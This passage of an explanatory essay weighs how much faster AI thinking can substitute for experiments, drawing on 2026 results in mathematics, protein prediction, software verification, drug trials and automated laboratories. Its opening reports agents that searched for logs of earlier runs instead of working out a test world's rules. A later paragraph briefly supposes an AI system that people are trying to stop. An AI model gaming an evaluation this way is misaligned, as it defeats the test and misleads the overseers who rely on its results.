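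Even the rules of an invented world can leak to the agents. In early runs, agents sometimes looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules afresh. Rowstron and Chadha fixed this by isolating each run, which is much easier than removing a fact from a trained model. They have also kept the rules secret so that future models cannot learn them. They still worry that if AI models help to design such worlds, the rules may be easy for AI models to guess. Scientists studying nature also can't assume that there are about five rules or that the available instruments can reveal them all.

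### Using other people's measurements

Albert had to make its own measurements, but AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, made none. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to measure in a laboratory. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of about 200 million.

The second version of AlphaFold, which appeared in 2020, learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured. Biologists had been collecting these in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. AlphaFold has produced roughly 1,200 predictions for every measured shape it learned from. It also uses the amino acid sequences of related proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein.

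DeepMind tested AlphaFold in a contest where the organisers hold back protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. About two-thirds of its predictions were comparable in quality to the measurements. AlphaFold could not have memorised these shapes, so the contest separates recall from inference much more cleanly than testing a model trained on old books does. The contest did not test the ability to choose experiments, since biologists had spent half a century deciding which proteins to measure.

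Shalyt and colleagues point out that AlphaFold predicts without an explicit theory. They compare such systems to ancient astronomers, who could forecast eclipses without knowing about gravity. They divide discoveries in physics into three kinds: predictions and devices, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. They list AI examples of the first two kinds, but only a question mark for the third.

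Simple programs can also find some of the order behind old measurements. Aya Abdelhaq, Pellegrino Piantadosi and Fernando Quevedo at New York University Abu Dhabi gave an AI system data on particles that physicists had discovered in the 1950s and 1960s. WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) reports that the system identified organising principles behind dozens of these particles without being given the mathematics that physicists had used. The system could not have recalled these principles from textbooks, but the researchers chose its data with hindsight. Murray Gell-Mann had worked out one of these patterns himself. It had a gap, and in 1962 he predicted the particle that would fill it. Physicists at Brookhaven found it in 1964 after searching about 100,000 photographs from an accelerator.

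Biologists likewise still need laboratories to check an unusual AlphaFold prediction, and drug developers need them for much more. Hassabis calls protein structure an important but small part of drug discovery. Researchers must also find a compound that binds to the right part of the protein, reaches it in the body and is not toxic. He considers some of these problems harder than protein structure, and there is no public archive of data on them as large and consistent as the Protein Data Bank. He hopes AI will cut the average time to produce a drug from ten years to months or even weeks. AI may be able to speed up the design of the compound that much, but the trials that follow have to last long enough to show what it does to people.

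## What AI has achieved with and without physical access

If a lack of physical access is what holds AI back, the biggest advances should be in mathematics, which needs no patients or cell cultures, then in software, with medicine some way behind. Defector's opinion article *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* proposes a similar order, from fields that rely on deduction to fields that rely on experiment. The results of 2026 fit this fairly well. AI research depends on experiments, but they run on computers, so its rapid progress is consistent with the pattern.

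### Six months of mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months before the post, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI did not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples.

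On 6 October OpenAI published solutions to 372 problems at once. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had posed about 4,000 problems and has not released data on the ones its model failed to solve. The success rate was therefore about 9%. For 127 of the solved problems, OpenAI also published a version of the solution in code that a computer can check line by line.

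According to Aaronson, the model spent an average of only about three hours of computing on each solution, in a single attempt. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would produce about 1.1 million tokens in that time. Epoch AI equates 240,000 tokens with a working day of human thought, so this is less than a week's work. The total may be several times higher, because OpenAI's most expensive models follow several lines of reasoning at once. But whole research communities had worked on some of these problems for decades, so speed can't be the main explanation. In this field, the model's thinking was better than a capable person's, step for step, so it was not a human-equivalent mind.

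An earlier success suggests one reason. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than he had thought possible. Aaronson points out that the solution needed algebraic number theory, which hardly any specialists in this kind of geometry know. He adds that most of them had been trying to prove Erdős right. A fast human mind could have learned the number theory in an afternoon of calendar time, but it would first have needed some reason to think the theory would help.

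### The 3-SAT result

On 16 October 2026 an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The algorithm was fast enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that an OpenAI model reached an almost identical argument the same day. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI had a computer-checked version one day later. Three scientists then spent ten days making the proof readable.

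People also worked quickly once they knew the answer, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the release, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). In The Standard's interview, Russell Impagliazzo said that AI may soon do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

The size of the improvement is easy to misjudge. For a problem with n true-or-false values, the best earlier method took about 1.307^n steps, which is e^(0.268n). OpenAI's takes roughly e^(n/√log n). If we read that formula with natural logarithms and ignore any hidden constants, the new method needs fewer steps when

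1/√(ln n) < 0.268

which means n must be above about 1.1 million. At that size, either method would take around 10^132,000 steps, so no computer could run it. The computer-checked version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes, though still enough to refute the hypothesis. Chip designers solve 3-SAT problems every day with programs that do well on the cases they usually meet, and the new algorithm doesn't help them.

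The coincidence of dates matters when estimating what many copies of a model could achieve. Two companies had trained their models separately, yet the second model's work added almost nothing to the first's. Work by copies of a single model would probably overlap even more.

### One agent or ten thousand?

Most of OpenAI's 372 solutions came from one model working from a single prompt, which told it to solve the problem completely even if nobody had done so before (thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). In August, OpenAI had reported ten results whose tokens would have cost about $2,000 in total (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). People then wrote up those results with the model's help.

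Other results needed teams. The largest effort concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI showed in September 2026 that it can, using 10,000 agents directed by its mathematicians. According to OpenAI, groups of agents first tried different approaches. The company then used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that went on to find the solution. The whole effort took 88 hours.

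OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, according to company figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. They averaged one message for every 48,000 tokens, or about an hour and a half of human thought. The small teams that Kim and colleagues tested had about 170 tokens of reasoning per turn. OpenAI's agents therefore did most of their thinking alone, which may be why such a large group was useful at all.

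Two projects at Anthropic were smaller. In one, a member of staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the Riemann zeta function and the distribution of prime numbers. Claude didn't prove it, but used about 60 subagents, which refereed each other's work, to find a new related bound (Anthropic describes the method). In the other, dozens of agents turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The last column of the table shows how long one mind with a speed-up factor of 1,000 would take to do the same amount of thinking, if it never slept.

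| Project | Time taken | Output tokens | Equivalent human thought | One 1,000-fold mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta function bound | 1.5 days, after an earlier session | 31 million | 6 months | 1 hour |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | 11 days | 6 billion | 100 years | 8 days |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | 130 billion | 2,200 years | 6 months |

The fast mind would be far ahead of the team on the first project, only just ahead on Fermat, and far behind on Navier–Stokes, where the agents together were thinking at the rate of more than 200,000 people working full-time. However, the single mind might need less thought. Many of the agents must have explored the same dead ends, and one mind would have to explore each only once, as long as it remembered doing so.

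Memory was the main difficulty in the Fermat project. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. These attempts contributed only about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof. The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of every statement and the statements it depends on. Anthropic says the agents used the graph to decide what to prove next, and that it made up for their failing memory and let them work in parallel. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, considers the proof too large and interconnected for any single agent. This may be true of current models, but a single fast mind could use the same graph.

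Some mathematical work benefits about equally from a faster machine or from more machines. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) recounts the search for the shortest route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found it in March 2003, but the proof that no shorter route existed was not finished until May 2004. The full computation used about 85 years of processing time, spread over many machines. One machine 1,000 times as fast would have needed about a month. The work divides well because each computer can rule out a set of routes without using the others' results.

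### What the models took from mathematicians

The Fermat project depended most heavily on earlier work. Andrew Wiles published the proof in 1995, and Claude followed a simplified account of it by three other mathematicians. Claude had to supply every step they had considered too obvious to write down, which was a huge amount of work, but it didn't have to discover why the theorem is true.

The origins of the Navier–Stokes solution are disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this. He said the company's model had solved a related problem, about the simpler Euler equations, in a completely different way. The model's solution of the full problem did use a method similar to Buckmaster and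 Alpöge's.

Even on OpenAI's account, other people's work helped. The company says it began the effort after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Even without any mathematics, such a rumour is valuable because it suggests that the problem is within reach and worth thousands of agents' time. A mind working in isolation would have to decide when to give up without that evidence.

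One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even finding a good approximate answer is very hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent several weeks studying the proof with colleagues and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a talk abstract that Aaronson reproduces, Moshkovitz says the main innovation is a new way to encode information, which fits into a larger argument of a kind that specialists already knew. Moshkovitz had earlier complained that the paper named many previous results without explaining why they applied.

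Credit for the Riemann hypothesis itself is harder to divide. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean long, and the organisation that develops Lean confirmed it the next day, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Others soon reduced it to 300,000 lines. Alpöge is an accomplished mathematician, so the proof shows what an expert and an AI can do together, but outsiders can't tell how far either would have got alone.

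### Proofs about software

Computers can also prove things about programs. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to try to make it crash. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into exact mathematical statements. It then proved that 239 entry points in the libraries, the places where other programs call on them, would not crash under stated conditions. It also found hundreds of bugs. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, so ordinary tests had missed it for years.

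Anthropic compares this with seL4, an operating system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished verifying in 2009 after 20 person-years of work. About nine of those person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The comparison doesn't show that Claude did 123 times as much, because its proofs establish less. Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of code do what its specification requires. Anthropic's proofs mostly rule out certain kinds of crash, in single-threaded programs for one type of processor, for inputs up to a set size. Such proofs don't show that a program's output is correct, so a decompression library that always returned an empty file would pass.

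The difference in scope suggests a limit that faster thinking would not remove. To prove that a program works, somebody must first define what "works" means, and Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it. A fast mind could write a specification for hospital software in seconds, but it would need to watch nurses use the software to find out whether the specification was right.

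According to Metz, AI models learned to write such proofs by trial and error, using Lean to check each attempt. A model can't practise drug design this way, because it would have to wait years to learn whether each drug worked. AI's lead in mathematics may therefore be due partly to better training and partly to not needing a laboratory, and comparing fields can't show how much each contributed.

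### A drug that has to wait

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein that drives the scarring and to design a molecule that blocks it. After about 18 months, in early 2021, it had a candidate ready for further testing. Trials in people followed, including one in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the company needed a much larger trial. It dosed the first patient in that Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, according to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*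 (September 2026).

The project would take ten or eleven years from start to approval. If a fast mind had done the first 18 months of work in an afternoon, it would have shortened the project by about a seventh. The real saving would be smaller, because those months included making molecules and testing them in cells and animals.

Choosing better drugs to test could save more time than choosing them faster. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If a fast mind could use existing data to double the success rate, companies would need half as many trials for each approved drug, although each trial would take as long as before. Rentosertib is only one drug and has not finished its trials, so it doesn't show whether AI can do this.

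Many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

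These are people's impressions, and a longer list of ideas is not necessarily a better one. But arithmetic leads to the same result. A laboratory that can test 10 ideas a year and has 12 new ones each year adds 2 to its backlog annually. If AI doubles the number of ideas to 24, the laboratory still tests 10 and adds 14 to its backlog. It benefits only if the 10 it picks from 24 are better than the 10 it would have picked from 12.

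### Laboratories that AI directs

Robots can increase the number of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory. Its task was to reduce the cost of making a protein in a mixture of cell machinery and other ingredients, without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost was 40% lower than with the best earlier method.

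Each round had about 6,000 reactions, so the laboratory relied on running many tests at once rather than long series of tests. The task also suited robots unusually well because the reactions are quick, use tiny amounts of liquid, and produce a glowing protein that a machine can easily measure. People still had to handle the ingredients and improve the laboratory's procedures, and the saving may not carry over to other proteins.

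Automation can also produce mistakes quickly. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the data the following year and concluded that none of the materials was new. They argued that in many cases the software had misidentified a known compound as a new one because it got the arrangement of the atoms wrong. More thought, or a brief check by a chemist, might have caught these errors.

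### AI research and its scarce computers

In AI research, an experiment usually means training or testing a model, so a researcher with enough chips doesn't need a laboratory. The evaluator METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the acceleration.

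This is the best public estimate of its kind, but outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. By Amdahl's law, progress would double if AI made half of the work nearly instantaneous and left the rest unchanged. It would also double if AI made every part twice as fast. The overall speedup therefore does not show how much of the work is waiting, or whether the help came from faster thinking, better ideas or more copies.

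*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), tests more directly whether thought can replace experiments. They gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and compared it with 24 human experts. The model or the expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently. For a company short of chips, this is like having 2.3 times as many, at least for tasks of this kind.

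That supports the assumption in Davidson and Houlden's model that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, though only over a modest range. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, or roughly a tenfold gain in ten months. The gain came from newer models, so it is evidence for better judgement rather than speed. To find out what speed adds, Jaffe and Sherburn would have to give the same model more time to think before each experiment.

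### Help from people

Nobody has yet run a system that thinks about as well as a capable person at two very different speeds on the same long project. Current models are too uneven for that test. Some solved famous problems in three hours, but related models failed to retain what their own team had proved the week before. If such a model succeeds where people failed, its speed may have mattered less than its knowledge of two distant fields. Its failures may be due to poor memory.

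All these systems also had owners who wanted them to succeed. Companies provided chips and electricity, and often chose the problem. Volunteers had spent years building Mathlib, the library of computer-checked mathematics that the Fermat proof depends on. Patients agreed to take rentosertib. A system that people were trying to stop would have much less of this help, and the results of 2026 don't show how far it would get.

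Even encouragement may have mattered. Jarred Sumner, the Anthropic employee who asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, is not a mathematician, and most of his messages were variants of "keep going". But Claude's first 650 ideas had all failed, and it began the search that found the new bound only after he told it to try again.
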